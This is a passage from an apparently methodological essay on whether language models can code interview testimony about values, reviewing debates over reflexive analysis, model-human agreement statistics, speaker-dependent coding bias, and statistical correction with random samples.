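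The letter applies only to reflexive thematic analysis and other approaches in which the researcher's interpretation makes the findings, including some forms of phenomenology, the study of lived experience. Its authors accept that researchers can automate content analysis based on counting words. The letter therefore clearly applies to the *Vulnerable Populations* study, which gave the reflexive phases to a model, but not to Smart Coder, which uses a fixed rubric.

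The letter can start to apply to a project on values partway through. It doesn't cover counting how many people asked for truthfulness, but it does apply if the researchers go on to interpret what those people meant by the word and present that interpretation as a reflexive theme.

This distinction is hard to defend, though, because the reasons for it also apply to codebook research. If models cannot make meaning, they cannot make it there either, and a coder who files "my name on the chart" under *accountability* has to decide what the nurse meant. The signatories could answer that a fixed codebook settles most of the interpretation in advance. That is plausible for a code such as *mentions paperwork*, but much less so for *fears losing her own judgment*.

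Other critics extend the objection beyond reflexive work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025) opposes generative AI in qualitative research generally, arguing that its risks outweigh its benefits. One of those risks is that researchers cannot see how their central instrument reached its output. If the balance of risks changed, critics who argue this way would have to reconsider, but the argument about meaning would be unaffected.

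### What a positioned reader might hear

The letter is about research method, not testimony about AI. The four invented cases below extend its argument to the kind of material a value specification might draw on.

An interviewer asks a warehouse worker whether he would trust an AI system to set the shifts. "Oh, I'm sure it'll have our best interests at heart," he says. A capable model may well recognise the sarcasm and code the passage as *distrust of AI*. But an analyst who has spent a week at the warehouse might know that management used the same words when it last changed the rota. In that case the worker is talking about his employer, and a better scheduling system would not address his complaint.

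An interviewer asks a woman who cares for her father whether an AI companion could sit with him after lunch. She pauses for ten seconds, then answers, "It's only the afternoons." The transcript may or may not mark the pause, but the interviewer remembers it and remembers her looking towards the next room. A model that reads only the transcript lacks these memories, as does a human coder who joined the project last week. The example is a good argument for letting interviewers analyse their own interviews, and a weaker one for preferring people to machines.

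Suppose a nurse says she would gladly hand over her charting, then says half an hour later that writing up her notes is when she notices what she has missed. A program that scores each mention as for or against will record one of each and call her view mixed. A reflexive analyst might treat the contradiction as the finding. The nurse wants to be rid of the two hours she spends charting but keep the chance to notice what she has missed, and neither full automation nor none would give her both.

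In the last case, a man says of AI advice about his mother's final weeks, "That's in God's hands." He may be rejecting advice from an AI, saying that nobody, including doctors, should make such a decision, or politely closing a painful subject. An analyst who shares his faith might know which he means, and an outsider should realise that she can't tell and needs to find out more. A model could list all three readings, perhaps more fully than the outsider could. But the signatories would say that interpretation also needs a reader who prefers one of them for reasons she can give and examine.

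In the first two cases, the model is limited in large part by missing information. A team could close some of the gap by adding the interviewer's notes to the prompt. The signatories would still object that nobody had interpreted the notes, so their argument cannot rest on such examples alone.

### Replies that ask for evidence

The most direct reply in the same journal is *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published online in February. It opposes categorical rejection, a ban with no exceptions. A critic of such a ban needs to show only one acceptable use, which is far easier than showing that models interpret well. However, the article's full title refers to qualitative analysis in general, while the signatories limited their rejection to reflexive work, so an acceptable use in codebook research would not count against them.

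Stefano De Paoli makes the case for evidence at greater length in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, a paper from December 2025. He takes his approach from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's. De Paoli likewise asks whether a person and a model working together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's, and sets aside whether the model understands the interview. He argues that nobody can inspect another person's understanding either, so it is a mistake to reject an analysis that meets accepted standards because no human made it. He answers a colleague's claim that models will never grasp irony by saying that he knows many people who don't, and has never doubted that they are real people. His reply is fair up to a point, but a research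 team would be unlikely to choose someone who misses irony to interpret the warehouse worker.

His main target is an experiment that Jowsey led before the letter. Her team asked Microsoft's Copilot to carry out a thematic analysis of each of five published datasets. One dataset came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, which included 12 parents and 21 practitioners. Copilot returned eight themes, all about the parents. It also supplied eight quotations, but it had made up seven and altered the other.

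De Paoli blames the team's design, which put a whole dataset into one prompt and requested every phase of the analysis at once. He reran that dataset with GPT-4o, coding one interview at a time and asking for themes in a separate step. This time he got eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. He then checked 21 of the model's quotations against the transcripts and reports that he traced all of them, although the model had left words out of four.

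The rerun shows that Copilot's failure did not prove what language models in general can do. The rerun is weaker evidence that the new analysis was good. De Paoli matched the model's themes to the published ones himself, mainly by their labels, and the published theme on trauma had no counterpart until he ran both groups together. Labels such as "Support System Dynamics" also look like topic summaries rather than themes.

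In one of the shortened quotations, a practitioner explained that her service wants parents to attend group therapy but never has any childcare, and added "that again is a basic". The quotation published in the original study includes that remark, but GPT-4o cut it and joined the rest into one sentence without marking the cut. De Paoli regards this as the sort of tightening that writers do all the time. But in the deleted remark the practitioner says what parents should be able to count on, and a study of values would need it more than the rest of the sentence.

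If step 3 of the signatories' argument is right, neither experiment affects the argument. Copilot would have failed to make themes even if its quotations had been flawless, and GPT-4o would be no closer to making them, despite its improvement. By testing Copilot, Jowsey's team accepted that performance has some bearing on whether to use a model, but under the letter's central argument performance is irrelevant.

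Goh runs AILYZE, a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in this question. He describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions in which a model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the researchers had dismissed it. The disagreement made them reconsider what they counted as reasoning, and Goh concludes that a model can prompt researchers to be reflexive without being reflexive itself. His example does not challenge step 3, because the researchers did the new interpreting. It counts against step 5, since they would not have reconsidered without the model's coding.

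Goh also accuses the signatories of failing to question their own assumptions and explains the ban as a defence of professional identity. Even if he were right about their motives, that would not show their argument is wrong.

De Paoli cites only one response from a letter author, an online post in which Deborah Lupton, replying to comments on the letter, asked whether "AI Worship" was the new religion. He agrees that some people treat models as oracles but denies that the charge fits researchers who test them. Neither her post, as he reports it, nor his answer addresses what makes something a theme.

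### What evidence could settle

Some of the dispute can be tested. Interviewers could ask the warehouse worker and others like him what they meant by an ironic remark, then check how often a model, an outside analyst and someone who knows the workplace interpret it as the speaker intended. If the model did as well as the insider, that would count against the prediction that it misses such meanings. Researchers could also test whether the model hinders interpretation by comparing the analyses of people who first read the material alone with those of people who start from a model's codes. The energy use and the moderators' working conditions are also matters of fact, though people may still disagree about how much harm a study can justify.

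No experiment of this kind can show whether a matching set of words amounts to a theme. De Paoli doubts that the two philosophical positions can be reconciled and proposes relying on evidence instead. But in his own test he assumes that an analysis is good if its results resemble a human analyst's. The signatories reject that assumption because they think a theme depends on someone having made it. Their own definition of interpretation rules out any result from a model, so each side's argument persuades only people who already share its view of interpretation.

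Research on values for AI systems does not have to wait for this disagreement to be settled. In a reflexive study, the finding is the researcher's own interpretation, so it matters who made it. A project that gathers testimony to guide an AI system also claims that particular people want particular things, which those people can dispute. A researcher can show the nurse the sentence "Participants valued efficiency but raised concerns about over-reliance" and ask whether it is what she meant. If she says no, it makes no difference that a person wrote it. If she recognises a model's sentence as hers, the signatories have shown only that the team should not call it a reflexive theme, not that the team should discard it. Their case is stronger if she asks why the summary leaves out the patient, because only someone who has read her interview can answer her honestly.

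## What agreement with human coders shows

Researchers with thousands of participants can't check every label with the person who spoke, so they usually compare a model's codes with a human coder's on some of the material. If the two agree well enough, they let the model code the rest. This comparison treats the human codes as the standard, even though trained coders often disagree with each other. Agreement also depends heavily on the task, since applying an existing codebook to a short message is easier than developing codes from an hour of conversation.

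### Agreement since 2023

The first tests used models that developers have long since replaced. According to Wang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 apply a codebook and measured a kappa of 0.61 with two categories but 0.38 with four.

Later models handled many more categories. Wen, Clough and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, had GPT-4o sort excerpts under the United Nations' 17 development goals, and kappa reached 0.65. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), the same model applied 49 codes to a focus group, with an average kappa of 0.71. The texts and codes differ from those used in 2023, so the gain may not be due entirely to the better model.

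Liu and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because their five models coded the same teachers' messages from the same prompt. GPT-4o found 27% of the codes that people had assigned and left 41% of messages uncoded, compared with 2% for people. Claude Opus 4.8 found 50% of the codes and GPT-5.5 found 48%. The newer models missed fewer codes, but a slightly smaller share of the labels they assigned matched a person's (42% and 45%, against 50% for GPT-4o). Studies that used GPT-4o may therefore overstate how much a 2026 model would miss, though even the best of the five missed half of the codes that people had assigned.

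Inductive studies need other measures, since the model's labels rarely match the human coders' word for word. Some use cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when they match completely. In *LLM-TA*, Raza, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to draw themes from nine focus groups with parents of children with a rare heart condition. They instead counted how many of the human coders' themes had a close match among the model's.

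| Study | Text | Model | Task | Human coders | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Policy interviews | GPT-4 | Deductive | 4 | Kappa, people coding unaided | 0.44 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | Excerpts from charity reports | GPT-4o | Deductive | 1 | Kappa | −0.08 to 0.95, depending on the code |
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, 2026 | One focus group | GPT-4o | Deductive | 3 | Mean kappa over 49 codes | 0.71 |
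| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Short teacher transcripts | GPT-4.1 | Deductive | 2 | Kappa | 0.61 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Teachers' messages to an AI platform | Five models | Deductive | 3 | Jaccard overlap | 0.30 (0.52 between people) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 interviews | GPT-4 | Inductive | 2 | Cosine similarity of themes | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Raza and colleagues, 2025 | Nine focus groups | GPT-4o mini | Inductive | 3 | Human themes with a match | 75% to 100% |
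| *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, 2025 | 15 interviews | 2025 models | Inductive | 2 | Choices by four blind evaluators | Model's codes chosen 61% of the time |

The best evidence on recent models comes from short texts. None of the deductive studies used a model newer than GPT-4o to code full-length interviews, which most projects on values would need to do.

### One model, three kinds of judgment

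Agreement can vary more between codes than between models. Each year, staff at Tearfund, a Christian anti-poverty charity, read evaluations of its projects and code excerpts about the difference the projects made. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 162 excerpts that one expert at the charity had already chosen and coded. The model had to identify each excerpt's themes, whether the change it described was positive or negative, and whether it offered evidence of impact.

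GPT-4o's kappa was between 0.61 and 0.65 for themes, between 0.91 and 0.95 for the direction of change, and between −0.02 and −0.08 for evidence of impact. The negative values mean that it agreed with the expert slightly less often than chance would predict. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did no better than 0.01. Averaging GPT-4o's three results would give a kappa of around 0.5, which would not represent its agreement on any of the three tasks.

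Two of the study's examples suggest why the last judgment is hard. The expert did not count an evaluator's statement that income support "has proven instrumental in enhancing participants' income levels" as evidence of impact, but did count a remark that the data suggest depression is not a key problem in one community. She seems to have separated claims of success from reports of data. Wen and colleagues attribute the model's failure to evaluators' differing methods, which left it without a uniform standard. That may be right, but only one expert coded the material, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed with her either. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the model failed or that the code was too unclear for anyone else to apply.

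Testimony about values calls for the same three kinds of judgment. A model should easily recognise that the nurse welcomes help with charting, and it would probably put her remark about the sepsis alarm under a sensible theme. But writing a value specification also requires judging what role a remark plays. "It's still my name on the chart" could be a complaint about hospital rules or a condition for accepting the system at all, and good agreement on themes does not show that a model can distinguish the two.

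These figures also apply only when somebody has already found the relevant passages. When GPT-4o picked excerpts from ten reports itself, it found 53% of those the expert had chosen, and only 41% of its own picks matched hers. Recall ranged from 29% in one report to 83% in another. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because evaluators often repeat a point and the expert coded each point once.

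The charity's expert coder later reviewed the excerpts GPT-4o had selected from five reports that nobody had yet coded. She complained that some were irrelevant, but her impression was that the model had missed few relevant ones. She may have been right about those five reports, but a reviewer who reads only the model's selection is unlikely to notice what it left out. On the ten reports that could be checked against an independent list of excerpts, the model had missed nearly half of those listed.

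### What a high average can hide

Suppose the nurse's hospital project has 1,000 passages, and a person gives the code *screen before patient* to 50 of them. The model gives it to 10 of those 50 and to no others.

| | Model: applies | Model: does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: applies | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Person: does not apply | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 passages, or 96%. Agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.941, which gives

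κ = (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) ≈ 0.32

The model applied the code to 10 of the 50 passages where the person did, so its recall is 20%. The 96% agreement gives almost no reassurance, because a model that never used the code would still agree with the person on 95% of passages.

Kappa shows that something is wrong here, but not whether the model applies the code too rarely or too often. A second model that found all 50 passages but also attached the code to 165 others would have a kappa of about 0.32 as well. The worry would almost disappear from the first model's findings, while the second model's would make it look more than four times as common as the person found it to be.

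Averaging kappa over all codes mostly hides a low kappa on one of them. If *screen before patient* is in a codebook with 19 other codes, and the model reaches a kappa of 0.75 on each of those, the mean is 0.73. The mean would be 0.71 if the model had missed all 50 passages, and 0.76 if it had coded all of them correctly. A reader who sees only the mean cannot tell these cases apart. Pooling all the decisions before calculating kappa, as Wen and colleagues did for their themes, gives a rare code even less weight. The 40 missed passages would be 0.2% of 20,000 decisions.

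### Misses and misfires in a focus group

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, a study at the University of Cincinnati, four medical students spent an hour discussing an AI program that lets them practise on simulated patients. Three other medical students, all new to coding, built a codebook of 49 codes from the transcript, and two of them applied it and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o then compared each of the 48 speaking turns with each code, one pair at a time.

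| | GPT-4o: applied | GPT-4o: did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| People: applied | 94 | 28 |
| People: did not apply | 57 | 2,173 |

Agreement averaged 96% across the codes, but most of it came from the 2,173 decisions in which neither GPT-4o nor the human coders applied a code. A model that applied no codes would have scored 95%. GPT-4o's recall was 77% and its precision 62%, so it overused codes more often than it missed them.

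The mean kappa of 0.71 was above the researchers' benchmark of 0.60, but 16 of the 49 codes did not exceed that benchmark, and one had a kappa of zero. Only one code failed their benchmark of 80% for simple agreement. At least 15 codes therefore passed on simple agreement but not on kappa.

Even the kappas for single codes are unreliable, because the human coders applied each code only two or three times on average. If a code occurs in two of the 48 turns and the model finds only one of them, kappa is about 0.66, which passes the benchmark even though the model missed half the occurrences.

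One of the researchers went back to the transcript to see what had gone wrong with the weaker codes. Some of the misses are hard to explain. For example, GPT-4o did not apply *history taking* to a turn that contained the words "being able to practice that history-taking". Other misses involved an idea that continued from one turn to the next. A student said the program had ended her session while she was explaining a diagnosis, then added, "I was just explaining that he was having a heart attack, right?" The human coders coded the second remark as part of the same complaint, but the model did not, although its prompt included the neighbouring turns.

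Some of GPT-4o's errors came from treating a wish as an experience. When a student suggested adding check boxes for parts of the patient encounter, it applied *synthesizing information*, a code for a skill that students had practised in the program. A project about AI would have to watch constantly for this error, for example when someone says that a system should ask before it acts and the model codes this as a report that a system does.

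Some of the model's apparent errors were defensible. It applied *excitement* to several long turns that the human coders had not given that code, and when they reread these turns, they found that many did sound excited. The count of 57 misfires therefore includes some passages that the coders had overlooked.

### When the model makes up the codes

Inductive results depend even more on what researchers count as a match. *Medical Education Research* also had GPT-4o draw up its own codes, 137 in all. Two of the human coders judged that 43 of these matched a human code, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 were illogical or unsupported by the text. The model did well on features the students wanted added, but it missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those that compared the program with real clinical work. A project on values could lose important information this way, since a request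 such as "make it more realistic" is hard to act on without the comparison behind it.

Similarity scores give a more favourable picture of a model's themes than human judges do. At Tearfund, the average cosine similarity between GPT-4o's themes and the expert's was 0.76 for one set of reports and 0.79 for the other. The model's nearest counterpart to the human theme "Social norms interventions: Joint engagement of men and women" was "Gender Norms and Equality", which names a related subject but leaves out the approach. The charity's expert said she did not trust the model to provide useful themes on its own, though she thought it could help with brainstorming.

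Raza and colleagues used several measures of similarity. On the most generous, all twelve human themes had a match among the model's themes with each of the three prompting methods. But when they compared the human themes with each other, the same measure counted more than half of the pairs of different themes as similar, so a match on it is only weak evidence of agreement. On a stricter measure, in which a language model judged how far two themes overlapped, hardly any of the human themes counted as similar to each other, and between 9 and 11 of the twelve had a match among the model's themes.

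Broad headings are also easier to reproduce than the detail under them. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human coders on interviews with healthcare workers who had tried a virtual-reality simulation of stress at work. The model's main codes were comparable to the human ones, but the human coders produced more detailed codes beneath them. The kappa of 0.84 in the abstract measures agreement between two human coders, according to the methods section, but it appears in a sentence about the model's excerpts and could easily be mistaken for agreement between the model and people.

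### Asking a blind judge which codes are better

Agreement studies cannot show that a model coded a passage better than the human coder did, because they count every difference from the human codes as an error. The blind comparisons that supporters cite avoid this problem, because the judge does not know which codes are the human coder's.

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, four academics compared human and model codes for 24 passages from interviews about software engineers' well-being. In one passage, an interviewer asks how the company promotes diversity, and the engineer replies, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". Only the second label conveys what the engineer said.

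The four evaluators preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices, but much of that lead came from one evaluator, who chose them 20 times out of 23. The other three together chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53%, and one of those three chose them 10 times out of 24. All four evaluators agreed on only five passages, and they chose the model's codes each time.

The study suggests that polished wording may explain part of the preference, since the evaluators often praised the model's codes as concise and well phrased. In a second round, they rated another 24 sets of the model's codes on a scale from 1 to 4. The explanations of why a segment mattered scored highest, at 3.21, and the balance between surface and implied meaning scored lowest, at 2.59. The prompt had asked for semantic codes, so the low score may partly reflect the instructions. The evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation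 could make a weak code look better than it was.

These evaluators rated the models much more favorably than the Cincinnati coders, who rejected 42% of GPT-4o's codes as unreasonable. The models and prompts differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The Cincinnati coders also knew which codes came from the model and were comparing them with their own codebook, which may have affected their judgments.

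Liu and colleagues ran a larger blind comparison and a conventional test of agreement. Three trained people and five models applied a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages that educators had written to an AI platform for schools. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.30 between a person's codes and a model's, compared with 0.52 between people, so by the usual reasoning the models did worse. Part of the gap may be because the people had agreed in practice rounds how to handle borderline cases, while the models worked from the written codebook.

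Their judge was an education researcher who had taught in schools and had taken no part in the coding. The judge compared 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for one message and in random order, and could prefer either set, call both adequate, or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model, and the judge had a clear preference in 515 of those. The judge preferred the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the models' codes 250 times (48.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

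The overall result averages over models of very different quality.

| Model | Jaccard overlap with people | Human codes it also assigned | Blind choices won against a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 27% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 42% | 37% |

The first three together won 171 of 310 choices, or 55%, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost to people more often than expected by chance. With a different mix of models, the headline figure could have favoured either the models or the people.

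Liu and colleagues conclude that agreement is not enough to decide what to automate. Their results support that, but they also show that agreement is useful for identifying weaker models. The three models that agreed most with people also did best with the judge. Agreement was misleading only in making the stronger models appear to code worse than people.

Agreement could mislead in either direction for single codes. The human coders agreed fairly well with each other on *ELA Skills Development*, which covers reading and writing. Yet the judge supported the code in only 30% of the cases where just a person had applied it, compared with 61% of the cases where just a model had. The human coders seem to have shared a habit of using the code too sparingly. For *Tiered Scaffolding*, which covers support adjusted to pupils' different levels, the judge supported 86% of the disputed human uses and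 27% of the models'. Percentages for single codes are rough because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

These results depend on one judge, so nobody can separate the quality of the codes from that person's taste. The three stronger models assigned between 1.6 and 2.1 codes per message, and the human coders assigned 1.5 on average, so a judge who likes fuller labelling would tend to favour the models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have endorsed the human coders' reading.

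The material is also quite different from testimony about values. The educators were using a tool, not explaining what they care about, and the codes mostly record what kind of teaching task a message concerns. The codes most similar to codes for values are those that depend on an unstated purpose. People did far better than the models on 15 codes of roughly that kind, including *Tiered Scaffolding*. But the judge preferred the models on 12 other codes, including *Inquiry and Deep Questions*, which seems to require more than spotting keywords.

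Of the codes that people had given, 32% were not assigned by any of the five models, so combining the models' answers would not have recovered them. This result is directly relevant to what a summary might leave out. The study does not report how often the judge thought those human codes were right, so some may have been mistakes.

### What agreement allows one to infer about values

High agreement with human coders on a code, measured on many passages that carry it, is good evidence that a model will apply the code to similar text much as those coders would. That is enough to support some important claims, such as roughly how many people asked for truthfulness. If the model and the coders agree closely on that code, the model's count should be close to theirs.

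Agreement between a model and a human coder is not evidence that either understood the speakers. If both code a nurse's phrase "my name on the chart" as *accountability*, but she meant that she was frightened, they agree and are both wrong. High agreement also doesn't show that errors are spread evenly across speakers. A model could match the human coders on nine speakers in ten and consistently misread the tenth.

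Low agreement is a reason to reread the passages, because the model may not be at fault. The code may be too vague, as *evidence of impact* perhaps was. The model may have mistaken a wish for an experience, or the human coders may have applied the code too rarely. When the passage is about values, the speaker may also be ambivalent. The nurse wants to be rid of charting but also notices things while she does it, so two careful readers could reasonably code her differently. Forcing them to agree would raise kappa, but the coding would then leave out part of what she said.

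Claims that few people raised a point need the most care, because they depend on recall for that one code. In the hospital example, the model finds 10 passages about looking at the screen before the patient. If researchers have measured its precision and recall on a sample that people coded independently, they can estimate the true number by multiplying the model's count by precision and dividing by recall. Here precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, so the estimate is 10 × 1 / 0.2, or 50. A developer would then know that the worry is five times as common as the model's count suggests, but someone would still have to find the other 40 passages to learn what people said in them.

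## Whether coding errors depend on who is speaking

Dividing a model's count by its recall gives a fair estimate of how many people hold a view, but comparing groups this way is unfair if the model misses more of what one group says.

Suppose the hospital project grows to 1,000 nurses, half of whom grew up speaking the language of the interviews and half of whom learned it as adults. In each group of 500, 150 nurses (30%) say they want to look at the patient before the screen. Nurses in the first group tend to say so directly, while a nurse in the second might say that the alarm is useful, and that her first teacher always put a hand on the patient's forehead before anything else. The model finds 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second, with no false positives, so the measured rates are 27% and 18%.

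The nine-point difference comes entirely from the model's errors. Yet the model coded 92.5% of the 1,000 nurses correctly, and its kappa of 0.81 is well above the 0.61 that Smart Coder requires. The difference would also be statistically significant (p < 0.001), and more interviews would make it look more certain. A developer might conclude that nurses who trained abroad care less about keeping their own judgment, and so hospitals that employ many of them might have the feature that protects it switched off.

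Errors do less harm when they are equally common in both groups. If the true rate were 30% in both groups and the model missed a quarter of the cases in each, it would report 22.5% for both, which is too low but still equal. Missing the same share of cases would shrink a real difference, so that 30% and 20% became 22.5% and 15%, but it would not create one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction, from systematic error, such as worse performance for some linguistic styles or demographic groups.

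Correcting for average recall doesn't help either. The model's recall over all 1,000 nurses is 75%, and dividing both figures by 0.75 gives 36% and 24%, which increases the false difference to twelve points.

### Parents' hopes in Cox's Bazar

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for coding errors that depend on who is speaking. They used 2,407 open-ended interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The parents spoke Bengali or Rohingya, but the models read machine translations into English. An average interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words.

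Several of the 19 codes resemble codes for values. The sociologists used *ambition* for concrete goals, such as a child becoming a doctor, and *aspiration* for goals that are harder to measure, such as living with dignity. They divided aspirations into religious and secular ones. Other codes recorded parents' ability to help, including how much money and information they had and whether they relied on God.

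Ashwin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with 13 billion parameters. For each code, they gave the models a definition and four worked examples with reasons. They compared the results with those from iQual, a method they had developed earlier with others. iQual trains a small statistical classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding.

| | Mean F1 | Accuracy | Codes (of 19) on which errors varied with the interview's characteristics |
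|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 90.9% | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85.4% | 8 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% | 8 |

The last column shows whether a set of facts about each family could together predict the model's errors. These facts included refugee status, the parents' education, the child's sex, household income and experience of trauma. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 19 tests would find such a link by chance alone, but the single link found for iQual was too clear to attribute to chance.

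The count of ten codes for GPT-3.5 probably overstates how often its errors depended on the speaker, because the test also included the survey round in which the interview took place. The survey round was the strongest predictor for some codes and the only clear one for *high ability*, which marks parents who make extraordinary efforts for a child. Individually, refugee status predicted GPT-3.5's errors on four codes, and the parents' years of schooling predicted them on five. All the predictors together explained at most 12% of the variation in its errors on any code.

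Even so, the errors changed what a researcher would conclude. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees voiced low educational ambitions more often than their hosts did, and there was no clear difference between sons and daughters. With GPT-3.5's codes, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents seemed to have lower ambitions for their sons. When Ashwin and colleagues used iQual to extend the sociologists' coding to more interviews, they found weak evidence that parents had lower ambitions for their daughters.

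GPT-3.5 also distorted the comparison between values. The sociologists coded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 coded them about three times as often. It overused both codes, but the secular one much more. A ranking of these parents' values based on GPT-3.5's counts would therefore place religion much too low.

The comparison favours iQual in one respect, because it learned from the same sociologists whose codes served as the answer key. If they tended to misread refugees, iQual would have learned to do the same, and the shared mistake would have counted as correct. The study also can't distinguish a model's misreading from a bad translation.

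The models are also old. The journal version of Ashwin and colleagues' article appeared online in May 2025 and in the August 2026 issue of *Sociological Methods & Research*, and its keywords add Llama 3 to the earlier models. Nobody seems to have published a retest of these interviews with a 2026 model. Newer models miss fewer codes overall, as the tests on teachers' messages showed, but they could still miss more for some speakers than for others. Ashwin and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the problem would persist as models improved, and their hand-coded interviews would be a good way to test this.

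### Wrong conclusions from mostly right labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, asked how often a model's labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Many of these were about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

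The most capable models tested led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The smallest did so for half, which is no better than tossing a coin to decide whether a difference existed. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models and settings. Coding values seems closer to classifying ideology than to detecting humour.

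The usual precautions explained little of the risk. A model's accuracy accounted for 8% of the explained variation and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were by far the most likely to be wrong. Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between the risk and agreement among human coders, so a high kappa among human coders doesn't show that a model's labels are safe for comparing groups.

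A team that wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing among models and a few paraphrased prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference this way for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. They recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and publishing both, and a company that codes testimony about its own products would do well to follow this advice.

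These results come from 2025 models, tested mostly on texts unlike long interviews. They show that small labeling errors can change a conclusion, but not how often those errors depend on who is speaking.

### Language, status and culture

There is little direct evidence outside Cox's Bazar on whether coding errors depend on who is speaking, and some of the related evidence is reassuring. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with the judgments of people from different demographic groups. On two of three datasets, the model's error did not differ between groups. On the third, the model disagreed with 38% of Black evaluators' judgments and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. However, these groups were judging the texts, so the study does not show whether the model would misread a text more often when a Black speaker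 had produced it.

Details about a speaker's standing can also change a label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted models' labels by 12 to 13 points, and advises researchers to remove identifying details when identity is not part of what they are measuring. In the nurse's case, the team could delete the name of a famous teaching hospital, but removing her way of speaking would mean rewriting her words. The team should probably keep the fact that she is a nurse, because "my name on the chart" means little without it.

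Models sometimes refuse to label a text, and these refusals are easier to overlook because, as *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) notes, accuracy figures usually leave them out. The paper is about using models to guess people's demographic group from their names, and it predicts that refusals will be more common for some groups than others. The same could happen with interviews. If a model refuses to code passages about abuse, the people who talk about abuse are left out of the count while the model's reported accuracy stays high. Teams should therefore report refusals separately for each group.

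Claims about cultural bias in models' coding are more common than measurements of it. In *Evaluation of large language models within GenAI*, GPT-4o listed a lack of cultural understanding among its biases. That is plausible, but a model can produce such a list without anyone having measured whether it codes one culture's testimony worse than another's.

### Correcting the counts with a random sample

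Researchers can correct a model's totals without knowing in advance where the model goes wrong. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes one method, design-based supervised learning. People code a random sample of the interviews, and researchers use the differences between those codes and the model's to adjust the totals. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) works similarly.

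In its simplest form, the method replaces the model's code for each interview with a corrected value:

Ỹ = Q + (R / π) × (Y − Q)

Q is the model's code, 1 if it applied the code and 0 if it did not, and Y is the human coder's. R is 1 if a person coded the interview and 0 if nobody did. π is the probability that the interview would enter the human-coded sample. (Egami and colleagues use a further statistical model to improve on Q before they apply the correction, but the principle is the same.)

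Suppose the hospital team draws 100 nurses at random from each group of 500, so π is 0.2. The model's code stays the same if nobody hand-coded the interview (R is 0) or if the human coder agrees with it. If the model missed the value and the human coder found it, the corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.2) × (1 − 0), or 5. That nurse counts five times because she also represents about four others whose interviews the model miscoded in the same way and nobody checked.

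The model missed 15 nurses in the first group and 60 in the second, so the samples should contain about 3 and 12 of them.

| | First language | Learned as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 500 | 500 |
| Model's count | 135 (27%) | 90 (18%) |
| Missed cases in a sample of 100 | 3 | 12 |
| Correction | 3 × 5 = 15 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| Corrected count | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |

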